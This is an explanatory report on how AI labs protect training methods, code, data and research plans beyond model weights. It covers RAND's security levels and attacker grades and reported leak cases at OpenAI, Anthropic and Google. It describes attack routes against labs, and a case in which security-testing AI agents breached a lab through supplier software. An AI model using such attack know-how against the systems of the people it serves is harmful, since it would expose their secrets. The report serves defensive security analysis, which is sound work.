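# What AI lab security standards and commitments cover beyond model weights

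## What does an AI lab need to protect besides model weights?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Each model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called model weights, which it learns during training. A lab stores the weights as files, and anyone who copies the files and has suitable computers can run the model, so security standards for AI labs began with weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, set out five levels of protection for them.

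Besides model weights, a rival company or a foreign intelligence service would want a lab's training code, its data, its plans for the next model, and its staff's knowledge of which ideas failed. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to part of this material, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better, which RAND calls "algorithmic insights".

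### How a model is made, and what each stage leaves behind

The commercial labs with the most capable ("frontier") models do not publish a full account of how they make them, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, does so for its own models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of building a family of models, and the institute released the code, data, logs and intermediate files along with the weights. Olmo 3 is small compared with a commercial frontier model (its larger version has 32 billion weights), but the order of work is broadly the same.

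The Olmo team started with data, gathering web pages, academic PDFs and computer code. Removing duplicates left a pool of about 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). From that pool the team drew a training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, following its own rules on how much to take from each source and which high-quality text to repeat. This stage produces a dataset and, separately, the cleaning software and mixing rules.

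The next step is pretraining, in which the training code repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting each token from the ones before it. For the larger Olmo model, this took about 47 days on up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors. That includes two short extra stages, one heavy in mathematics, code and question-answering and one on long documents. Pretraining produces the first usable weights, checkpoints (copies that the team saved along the way), logs, and a list of settings that worked.

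Post-training then turns a predictor of text into a useful assistant. The team trained the model on examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then on problems where a good answer earned a reward. This took about nine days, much of it trial and error. Ettinger and colleagues write that the theory of post-training is less developed, so they ran each step several times with different settings. In one step they compared four learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights. Post-training therefore produces a record of what did not work as well as the final weights.

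The whole sequence took about 56 days and would have cost about $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. The team points out that this is the cost of applying a recipe it had already developed on models of 7 billion weights or fewer.

At a commercial lab, working out how to train a model can cost far more than the final training run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of that on the final training runs for its released models. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. This is an outside estimate for one company in one year. If it is roughly right, a lab's roadmap, planned experiments and record of failures are worth stealing in their own right, because a competitor who learns what works can skip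 most of that research.

Some of what the search teaches is never written down, and this unwritten skill and memory is usually called tacit knowledge. Hugging Face engineers write in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide to training language models, that published reports "only show what worked" and leave out the late-night debugging and the subtle bugs. Lewis Tunstall, who leads post-training at the company, writes in a lecture abstract that most of the decisions that mattered "never make it into the final paper". Both statements come from one company and neither is a measurement, but they fit the Olmo team's account of repeated tuning.

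| Asset | What it is | Where it usually sits | Does RAND count it as an algorithmic insight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers a model learns, enough to run it | Files on servers | No |
| Training code | Software and settings for cleaning data, training and testing | Code repositories, engineers' machines | Yes, where it implements a novel method |
| Methods | Techniques that make models better or cheaper | Code, documents, conversation, memory | Yes |
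| Datasets | The text and examples a model learns from | Storage systems | Raw data no, new ways of cleaning and choosing data yes |
| Research plans | Roadmaps, planned experiments, the record of failures | Documents, chat, meetings | RAND does not list them, though a broad reading takes them in |
| Tacit knowledge | Skill and memory that nobody has written down | People's heads | Yes, where it concerns a novel method |

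A developer can release a model's weights and still keep the other assets in this table private. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. Of these, 27 opened their weights but little else, with an average score of 5.19 out of 24. None of the 27 gave access to the training code or documented the data well enough for an outsider to replicate it. This is partly a result of how the releases were grouped, since a developer that had opened its code and data would have been in the other group. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on training a small model cheaply, notes that an independent group cannot reconstruct a training run without the exact data, its order and the complete state of the run.

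Weights can reveal some of the innovations that went into them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge, so a lab that loses its weights also exposes a little of its know-how.

### What counts as an algorithmic insight

RAND's definition covers "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or similar qualities. Both the idea and its working implementation count. The report sorts insights into three groups according to where in a model's life they apply, and gives public examples of each:

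- Pretraining and training-time insights change what a model learns from or how it learns. The transformer is the best-known case. It is a design that lets a model relate all parts of a text to one another at once instead of reading in sequence, which suits processors that do many calculations in parallel.
- Post-training insights improve a model after pretraining, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training steers the main model towards answers that score well.
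- Inference and deployment insights make a finished model run faster or cheaper, or get better answers out of it. With speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them, which shortens the wait.

These three ideas are public, so a lab can't keep the ideas themselves secret. RAND excludes such general machine-learning knowledge unless a lab has built it into a proprietary implementation. It also excludes weights, raw datasets and compute (the processing power used for training).

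The definition leaves two cases unclear. The first is a lab's carefully filtered training mix. RAND excludes raw datasets, but its appendix of examples includes large curated collections of text because choosing and cleaning the text takes skill, so the mix could fall on either side. The second is failed experiments. They do not improve any system, and every example in the appendix is a technique that worked. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also say that they mean all know-how that could meaningfully speed up a third party's progress, and a list of failed experiments would do that. A lab that relied on the definition alone to decide what to protect would have to settle both cases for itself, and would need another policy for its raw data.

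RAND also leaves the lab to decide which insights deserve protection. The report covers theft and leaks, and mentions sabotage only where it is relevant to them.

### Why some insights are harder to guard than others

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect. The most obvious is size. Their examples range from a new prompt format, which takes a few sentences to explain, to a custom training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code. Some useful details are small enough to pass on in one spoken sentence. For example, the learning-rate schedule for the larger Olmo 3 model warms up over 2,000 steps to a peak of 0.0006, follows a cosine curve down, and stops at 5.5 trillion tokens. The weights from that run fill about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

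Access is the number of people who need the insight to do their jobs. A small team can keep a trade secret to itself, but many techniques are useless until engineers and operations staff apply them, and each extra person or account gives attackers another way in. Medium is where the insight is stored, such as source code, a design memo, a board slide, the weights themselves or someone's memory, and it determines which kinds of attack can reach the insight. Observability is whether outsiders can infer the insight from the product. Any user can see that a model reasons step by step before it answers, so the general idea of a reasoning model could not stay secret after launch, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

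The insight's value to a thief also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how well it carries over to other models, hardware and tasks. Shelf life is how long it gives its holder an advantage, which can be weeks or years. That advantage can end when a better technique replaces the insight or somebody else discovers it independently.

RAND sees no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how much information it contains. Participants in its workshop said the transformer's central mechanism is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The workshop and its follow-ups drew on twenty specialists, and RAND supports the observation with examples, not a measured sample. The Olmo team's repeated tuning suggests that someone who hears an idea still needs further tuning to make it work, which gives a lab a little protection even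 when the idea is compact.

### One recipe in three places

Suppose a company wants to keep secret a training recipe like Olmo's. The recipe exists first as configuration files and scripts in a repository. An intruder with a stolen login or control of an engineer's laptop can copy them. The company can limit who may open the repository and log downloads.

The same recipe also exists in documents, such as a memo explaining why the team chose these settings, with tables of results, and a shorter slide version for management. These files are stored in a different system from the repository and probably have more readers. The repository's controls don't protect them, and a stranger on a train can photograph them on someone's screen.

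The people who worked out the recipe also remember it, and they can explain the gist to a friend at a conference, a recruiter or a new employer, perhaps without meaning any harm. Intelligence officers use the term elicitation for deliberately drawing information out of someone in ordinary-seeming conversation. Download logs don't capture these conversations, so labs need other protections, such as staff training, contracts, and limiting how many people know the whole recipe.

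The three copies differ in content. Code holds the exact numbers, while engineers' memories hold the reasons for them and the settings that failed. But each copy goes a long way towards restoring the others, since an engineer who remembers the recipe can rewrite the code. Securing only two of the three therefore gives a company little protection.

RAND uses this case to explain why its levels for methods each describe a complete security posture against a given class of attacker, rather than one set of controls for each type of insight. Weights allow a simpler approach. From the second of RAND's 2024 levels upwards, they stay on servers and off laptops, which removes whole categories of attack. Researchers cannot easily work on a method under that rule, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that fully isolating insights may be infeasible.

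### What a thief gains

Someone who steals the weights of a frontier model can run the model, adapt it with further training and make money from it without doing any research of their own. But they have only one model, and its value falls as better ones appear.

A stolen method can improve every model the thief builds from then on, even though the method itself is not a model they can run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this a "generative advantage" and argue that it makes certain insights, in some respects, more strategically valuable than any single model. Their case rests on reasoning, and they do not estimate the loss from any particular theft.

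Only someone with the necessary compute, data and engineers can carry out a stolen training recipe. A thief without them can still sell the recipe to a better-equipped buyer or use it to close one particular gap. The damage from a stolen recipe therefore depends much more on who ends up with it than the damage from stolen weights does.

RAND uses RLHF as an example. An adversary that obtained the core techniques before they were publicly described could have made any language model it was able to train far more usable and better aligned with what people want, even without obtaining anyone else's model. That benefit would have compounded with each later generation. The adversary's head start would have shrunk once the techniques were published, so the example depends as much on how long they stayed secret as on how powerful they were.

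The same example shows that the condition is weakest for post-training. Pretraining took up about 47 of the 56 days in the Olmo project, whereas a full set of trial runs for preference tuning, the step that uses pairs of better and worse answers, took about 18 hours on 64 processors per run. Someone who steals a post-training method does not need to pretrain a model, because open-weight models are free to download. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that post-training and inference insights may deserve particular attention because small teams, or even individuals, could use them to strengthen public models. They leave open whether labs should keep such methods secret.

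## What has leaked from AI labs besides weights?

Since 2023, outsiders and employees have obtained AI labs' internal documents and staff messages, and prosecutors say one engineer secretly recorded meetings. Only one of the cases below has ended in a conviction. The others rest on untried charges, civil claims, or what companies and their critics have told reporters.

### A recorder in an OpenAI conference room

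On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of a television. On 9 October, federal authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had been an engineer at the company since July 2025. OpenAI dismissed him.

The prosecutors' criminal complaint became public on 13 October. *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (ABC News, 2026) is an Associated Press account of it. According to the complaint, Alfozan had used a productivity tool to ask about the company's meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. Security cameras elsewhere in the offices recorded him near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to use the room. It had no camera, so the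 company added one after finding the device. On 5 October the new camera filmed him going in and checking behind the television.

CBS News, in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, adds that he left a bag unattended in another room the same day. Security staff opened it and found his ID and a second, similar recorder. Prosecutors also cite a chatbot account associated with his spouse, which someone used between 24 and 30 September to ask how to build, hide and remotely access a device that records continuously. The Los Angeles Times (2026), in *Here's what we know about the man*, reports that the requests included speech-triggered recording, a Wi-Fi connection and an encrypted memory card. If the finished device had a working Wi-Fi connection, whoever planted it may not have needed to return for the recordings.

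The charge is using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, so prosecutors don't have to show that anyone in the room discussed a secret. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and faces up to five years in prison. One of his lawyers called the allegations "wholly out of character" in a Wall Street Journal article that the Indian newspaper Mint republished. The lawyer also pointed out that prosecutors had charged Alfozan only under a recording statute, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

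Senior officials went further than the charge. FBI director Kash Patel said the device was meant to capture discussions of OpenAI's "super intelligence technology", and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, called the matter a national security concern. In a court filing on 18 October, prosecutors described frequent contact between Alfozan and a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors wrote that Alfozan might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government, or both, The Straits Times reported in *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. He had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His lawyers said he was applying for US citizenship and had an interview on 6 November, but Judge Alex Tse considered him a flight risk and kept him in custody.

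By late November the espionage theory had weakened. Prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November, Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. Hindustan Times quoted Tse in *‘No spy story’*: "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." But at the same hearing, a prosecutor said that investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. That is compatible with having no evidence of theft, because OpenAI employed him as an engineering lead and he could have had confidential material on a computer without stealing it. Whether he was entitled to have this material on that computer is still in dispute.

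Investigators also recovered 540 audio recordings from one of Alfozan's devices. In a court filing, prosecutors wrote that dozens of them captured meetings or conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026", and that many included what may be trade secrets. *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (Bot Mutiny blog, 2026) quotes the filing from a CNBC report. OpenAI thinks the conference-room device was installed on about 28 September, so if the prosecutors' dates are right, recordings from earlier in the month must have come from another device. It is unclear whether Alfozan took part in any of the conversations. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027, although the defence plans to ask for a delay.

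The hidden device put conversations at risk. OpenAI's staff used the room to discuss research, product plans and business development, and to brief government officials, so a recording could have revealed research plans and perhaps methods. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the employee had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, but that statement does not cover conversations. Nobody has publicly established what the device recorded or whether any recording reached another person.

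### Cathedral's way into Anthropic's business software

On 26 October 2026, the Washington Post reported that Cathedral, a cybersecurity start-up, had got into Anthropic's internal systems. Former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, founded the company that year. Cathedral had written a report on the exercise, and Anthropic confirmed part of it.

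Cathedral says its AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) took less than 12 hours to find a way into Anthropic. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that they reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. According to Inc. Russia's detailed summary of the Post's article, some of those messages were about Anthropic's advanced models.

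The agents exploited flaws in other companies' software, which Anthropic and many other businesses use for sales and administration. Anthropic says Cathedral first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. That software may well have been the harder target, but the agents still reached staff conversations through a supplier's product.

Cathedral had permission to test Anthropic's systems under a bug-bounty programme, in which a company pays outside researchers for the security flaws they find. The two companies disagree about whether Cathedral stayed within the rules. Anthropic says Cathedral did not disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with normal practice in security research. Cathedral reported the flaws to Anthropic in early October and also told the makers of the affected software.

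They also disagree about how serious the access was. Anthropic says it involved a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held basic account records and contact details for some customers and partners. *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* (TechRadar, 2026) reported that the access did not extend to source code or model weights. Anthropic also says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that it has no evidence of anyone else using the flaws. It disabled the affected services until the suppliers confirmed the fixes.

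Both companies had a commercial reason to describe the incident as they did. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services, including to three federal agencies, so a dramatic result helps its business. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI start-up Cognition, studied Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He said that connecting outside applications to company systems is a problem across the industry, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

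Even a limited set of sales and HR systems can hold know-how if staff discuss their work there, and Cathedral's list includes meeting transcripts and chat messages about advanced models. Neither company has published the messages, so outsiders can't tell whether they contained a method, a release date or ordinary office conversation.

### The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum

Three years earlier, in early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of how the company designed its AI technology. The details came from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

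This account comes from a July 2024 New York Times report that relied on two anonymous people who knew about the incident. The Czech site fZone summarises the report in *Hack vývojářů z OpenAI vyvolává mnohé obavy*. OpenAI's executives told employees about the incident at an all-staff meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also decided not to inform the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known links to a foreign government.

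The public learned of the theft more than a year after the staff did, and only because two people spoke to a newspaper. The executives did not disclose the theft because it involved design details rather than customer or partner data. But some employees worried that China or another adversary could steal the company's technology in the same way.

Nobody has published what the hacker learned. The forum posts could have described a method in enough detail to copy, or been too vague to help a competitor. The reports do not identify the hacker, and the view that no government was involved is the executives' own.

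### Employees who take files with them

The best-proven case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. A federal grand jury indicted him in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Prosecutors alleged that he moved confidential information from Google's network to his personal account while secretly working for two technology companies based in China.

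In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding. The Wall Street Journal reports that he stole thousands of pages of confidential information about Google's AI trade secrets and gave it to China. He did not need to break in, because he already had access to the network as an employee. Download logs can record events like the alleged transfer to a personal account.

Companies have made similar accusations in civil suits. Elon Musk's xAI sued an engineer who had left for OpenAI, claiming he had taken confidential files. OpenAI and Apple have also been in litigation over claims that poached employees took files to their new jobs. Mint's article mentions both disputes only briefly, and the claims remain allegations. A company may sue partly to discourage other employees from leaving.

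People often move between AI companies and take what they remember with them. Remembered know-how is much harder to trace than files on a personal account, which a court can examine. Prosecutors in the Ding case had thousands of pages of such files.

### How the labs have responded

OpenAI was already training its staff to recognise approaches by spies before anyone found the recorder. In one scenario, a spy with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and asks friendly questions about work over several visits. The scenario is meant to help employees notice this technique, called elicitation, when the questions seem harmless.

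OpenAI has warned staff that competitors and state-backed groups might offer them money, listen to them in cafes or try to seduce them, according to people familiar with the training who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. In one story, a US diplomat in Russia turned away a woman who had arrived at his hotel room with champagne, so the spies sent a second woman and then a young man. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

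Some of OpenAI's rules are more mundane:

- Staff should not wear the company's logo outside the office.
- On public transport, they should use a screen filter that stops other passengers from reading a laptop.
- They should wipe whiteboards after use, in case someone has recruited kitchen or cleaning staff.

These rules require few resources. It is unknown whether they work because none of the companies has published how often staff report suspicious approaches or how many of those reports turn out to be justified.

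The labs have also hired people with intelligence and law-enforcement experience. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation from November. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. In 2025 it also set up a national security advisory council, whose members include David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA.

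Labs are also restricting physical access. OpenAI puts turnstiles and "tented spaces" around parts of its offices, and it keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a Menlo Park building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The Financial Times based these details on a person familiar with each company's plans, not on inspections, so some of the measures may be planned rather than in place.

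At least some of these measures were in place before September 2026. OpenAI had a former FBI agent in charge of security and was training its staff when somebody planted the recorder. If the complaint is accurate, an engineer who wasn't authorized to use an executive conference room could still get near it repeatedly, and the room had no camera. But staff found the device about two days after it was planted, and OpenAI says its own models helped identify who planted it.

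The playground and hotel scenarios involve outsiders, while the prosecutors' case concerns an employee. Aviv Nahum, who runs Above Security, a start-up that sells tools for detecting insider risks, told the Journal that companies usually verify someone's identity and then trust what that person does. This can miss a threat that develops over time. Alfozan had been at OpenAI for about 14 months when the device appeared, so a check at hiring might have found nothing, whether or not the charge is true.

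Hiring checks address a different problem, applicants who use false identities. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic disclosed that such people had applied for jobs there and that it expected more. It also warned that state-backed groups and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. Companies list possible risks like this one in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but Anthropic reports the fake applications as something that has already happened. It does not say how many there were or whether any of the applicants were hired.

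### What former employees say

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until spring 2024, told the company's leaders after the forum intrusion that they were not doing enough to stop foreign actors from breaking in. He says OpenAI dismissed him for speaking up. *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (Portfolio, 2024) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson Liz Bourgeois denied this. She said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and shared his commitment to security, but disagreed with claims he had since made about its work.

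Whether he was right about security is separate from the dispute over why he left. The intrusion supports part of his concern, because someone did get into the messaging system. It gives less support to his warning about foreign actors, since OpenAI's leaders believed the hacker was acting alone. But a system that one person could break into would probably not have kept out an intelligence service.

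Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both companies. NDTV reported the remark in *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* without any evidence for it. Coxon may know things that he cannot disclose, but his figure is a personal estimate that outsiders cannot check.

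Coxon says AI labs do little vetting compared with defence contractors, and he wants mandatory background checks and possibly hiring restrictions like those in aerospace. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets personnel strictly, controls access and monitors insider risk. OpenAI said it treats protecting its technology, data and people as "a matter of national importance". Neither company has published its vetting rules, so outsiders cannot compare them with those of defence contractors.

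Security consultants also think the known cases are only part of the problem. Randy Watt, whose firm assesses threats for companies, told the Journal, "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there." He offered no data, and such warnings encourage companies to buy his firm's services.

### Would protecting only the weights have helped?

The last column of the table gives the likely effect if each lab had kept its weights on a few locked-down servers and done nothing else.

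| Case | Asset | Route | What is established | Would guarding only the weights have mattered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI conference room, 2026 | Conversations about research, products and business | Hidden recorder, allegedly planted by an employee | Staff found a device. Alfozan denies the charge, and the trial is pending | No, the target was speech |
| Anthropic and Cathedral, 2026 | Meeting transcripts, pay details, Slack messages | Flaws in suppliers' business software | Anthropic confirms limited access and disputes how serious it was | No, the researchers used other systems and did not reach the weights |
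| OpenAI staff forum, 2023 | Details of how OpenAI designed its technology | Intrusion into a messaging system | Two anonymous people described it to the New York Times | No, the hacker did not reach the systems that held the models |
| Google and Linwei Ding, indicted 2024 | Thousands of pages of confidential AI information | Employee moved files to a personal account | A jury convicted him in January 2026 | No, he took documents |
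| xAI and a departing engineer | Confidential files | Employee allegedly took them to a rival | xAI has made the claim in a lawsuit | Only if the files included weights |

A lab that takes weight security seriously also vets staff, monitors its network and controls who enters its buildings. Some of those controls would have helped in these cases. Monitoring for unusual transfers could catch an employee who copies documents, even if the lab installed it to protect weights. The benefit depends on whether the lab extends the controls to its chat service, document store and meeting rooms.

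Anthropic and other US labs have also accused Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger model's answers. A competitor can collect those answers by using the product as a customer would, without access to the lab's internal systems, so securing the weights or the office does not prevent it.

These cases came to light because OpenAI's staff found a physical object by chance, Cathedral reported itself, and two people told a newspaper about the forum. Undetected thefts leave no public record, so the table cannot show how common each route is. It probably overrepresents cases involving files and devices, which investigators can find, and underrepresents those in which an employee told someone what they knew.

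## What do RAND's weight-security levels cover?

By 2024, several AI companies had promised stronger security for riskier models, but their policies did not yet specify concrete measures. RAND (2024) tried to fill that gap with *Securing AI Model Weights*, based on interviews with 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists. The report lists ways to steal weights, grades attackers by their resources and describes five levels of defence. RAND offers the levels as a starting point for security teams, not a complete standard.

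### Why RAND chose the weights

One reason was how much a thief would gain from the weights, which combine everything a lab spent on computing, data and research. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use the model, the thief would then need only its architecture, meaning the layout of its layers and connections, and enough computing power to run it. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the computing at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

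RAND also chose weights because a lab has a realistic chance of guarding them. The architecture is much less information, so it can leak over a network or "in the mind of an engineer", and many more people need to know it. Labs often take training data from public websites or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they don't have exclusive control over it.

RAND left methods out partly because they are hard to protect. It says that keeping the architecture, training data and source code confidential is crucial to an AI system's security, but treats this as out of scope for its report. A lab that reaches one of the levels for its weights can't assume its know-how is equally protected.

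### 38 ways to steal a model

RAND identifies 38 attack routes. Fifteen are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software flaws, stealing logins, or finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure system. Seven involve physical access, such as a planted USB device, an armed break-in or a military takeover. Five work through people or the organisation itself, including bribery, extortion and training a spy to get a job at the lab. Five are specific to AI, including distillation. Three are attacks through suppliers, and three are technical spying, such as wiretaps.

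Before including an attack route, RAND normally looked for evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real system. It made exceptions for some AI-specific routes that most experts considered likely, and for a few advanced ones that several experts said states had secretly used.

The experts then estimated how feasible each route was for each grade of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5, assuming a single operation against an average technology company with basic security. If a route scored above 1 for a given attacker, RAND's matching security level had to include a defence against it. Eight routes were probably out of reach for the three weakest grades but feasible for at least one of the two strongest.

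The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, and they agreed that insiders were a serious risk. They disagreed much more about spying, physical break-ins and attacks through suppliers, so the scores are less certain for several of the attack routes that matter most for protecting know-how.

RAND counted an attack as successful only if it helped the attacker reach the weights. Its list of attacks includes eavesdropping, but a recording of researchers discussing a training method would count only if it also helped someone steal the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later added attack routes that target methods directly, such as elicitation.

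### Five grades of attacker

RAND grades an attacker by what it can bring to one operation. It calls the grades operational capacities, or OCs.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security specialist | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone, or skilled groups pursuing a low-priority target |
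| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists in hacking, spying and physical operations | One year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their few top-priority operations |

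The budgets exclude tools and access the attacker already has. A state that has already found a flaw in widely used software can exploit it against a lab at little extra cost. According to RAND, the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

An insider has far less money and expertise than a criminal syndicate but starts with access. RAND put both in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. Linwei Ding, the engineer in the Google trade-secrets case, fits OC3 as an insider. If a state trains someone and places them in a lab, the operation belongs in a higher category because it has the state's resources behind it.

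The grades date from 2024 and rate attackers partly by team size. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, noted that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in Linux, a widely used operating system. If AI agents can do more of this work, a small team may be able to carry out attacks that the table assigns to a larger one. Cathedral's account of its agents' attack on Anthropic suggests that this is already happening for some kinds of attack.

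### Five levels of protection

Each level should stop attackers in the category with the same number, and includes everything in the levels below it. RAND originally called the levels SL1 to SL5, but its 2026 report uses WSL, for weight security level, to distinguish them from the levels for methods.

| Level | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|
| WSL1 | A second login factor, software updates within about two weeks, access limits and logs, basic staff training |
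| WSL2 | Weights on servers only, stronger encryption, physical security keys, supplier reviews, outside penetration tests, phishing drills |
| WSL3 | A few central copies of the weights, restricted software for using them, two-person approval for changes to sensitive code, an insider-threat programme |
| WSL4 | Isolated storage for weights, hardware limits on outgoing data, secure processors, occasional integrity tests for employees |
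| WSL5 | Complete network isolation except for production use, supervised access for everyone, software and hardware only from in-house or extremely reliable sources |

WSL2 is mostly good corporate security applied thoroughly. It does not cover insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest remaining risks for a lab at this level.

WSL3 addresses insiders mainly by preventing authorised users from copying the weights. Researchers can't open the file directly, but they can send inputs to the model and receive its outputs, or run their own code on a machine that releases only a small amount of data. They can also work freely in an isolated room that no electronic storage may enter or leave. RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run code under the output limit, 50 use the isolated room and 20 copy the weights. Some of its experts thought that weights could not be secure unless the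 lab limited access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

At WSL4, a lab has to build its most critical protections into hardware instead of relying on software alone. One example is confidential computing, in which a processor shields data from the rest of the machine while working on it. The number of independent security layers rises from two at WSL3 to four at WSL4 and eight at WSL5, because RAND expects a strong state attacker to have ways through some of them. RAND says systems at the first four levels "can likely" stop their attackers, but that a WSL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the operations in OC5.

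### Which measures also protect know-how

Some of RAND's measures protect everything on a lab's network. Strong logins, prompt software updates, encrypted laptops and monitoring make both design memos and models harder to steal. WSL1 explicitly requires access controls for the codebase, the main data store and anything else the security team marks as sensitive. WSL2 adds a security review of every new supplier, which is relevant to the Cathedral case because its agents got in through other companies' products.

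These general measures still don't give code the same protection as weights. From WSL2 upwards, many of the strictest rules apply to "sensitive interactions", which means direct access to the weights and work on code that can reach them or affect the system's security. Two-person approval at WSL3, for instance, can stop an engineer from secretly changing the software that guards the weights, but not from reading the training code and learning the method.

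RAND's scope also leaves out much of the work in which labs develop methods. The research environment it considers is mainly for work on large trained models and excludes research on smaller ones. If a lab worked out its recipe on small models first, as the Olmo 3 team did, and followed only the weight-specific measures, it could complete the recipe before the strictest controls applied.

Other measures work only because weights are a large file that a lab can keep in a few known places. These include server-only storage, central copies, limits on outgoing data and secure processors. The isolated room at WSL3 also does little to protect methods. RAND's case for it assumes that people can carry very little out in their heads or on paper. That holds for a trillion weights, but a researcher can leave remembering the main idea behind a training run.

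RAND also recommends regular staff training on social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information), an insider-threat programme, integrity tests and personal protection for executives. A lab can use most of these measures to protect know-how, but keeping access lists small is much harder for methods than for weights.

At WSL3, RAND recommends sweeping premises for unauthorised devices about once a month, but lists this among the measures for guarding the weights and data centres. A lab that also swept its meeting rooms might find a hidden recorder. With monthly sweeps, though, a recorder like the one at OpenAI could still run for weeks before anyone found it.

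### Why file size matters

An outbound data limit shows most clearly how weights and methods differ. Suppose a hypothetical lab has a model with one trillion parameters (weights), each stored in one byte. The file is 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. If the lab lets no more than 10 gigabytes leave the protected system each day, a thief needs at least 100 days to remove the whole file, which gives the lab more than three months to notice.

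The same limit does almost nothing to protect a method. A 30-kilobyte training recipe, roughly ten pages of plain text, uses about three millionths of one day's allowance. A codebase of 50,000 lines, at 40 bytes a line, is 2 megabytes and uses about 0.02 percent.

RAND suggests much tighter limits than 10 gigabytes a day. For instance, researchers could run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but the server would release only 400 kilobytes an hour. The table applies both limits to the files in the example and to the larger Olmo 3 model.

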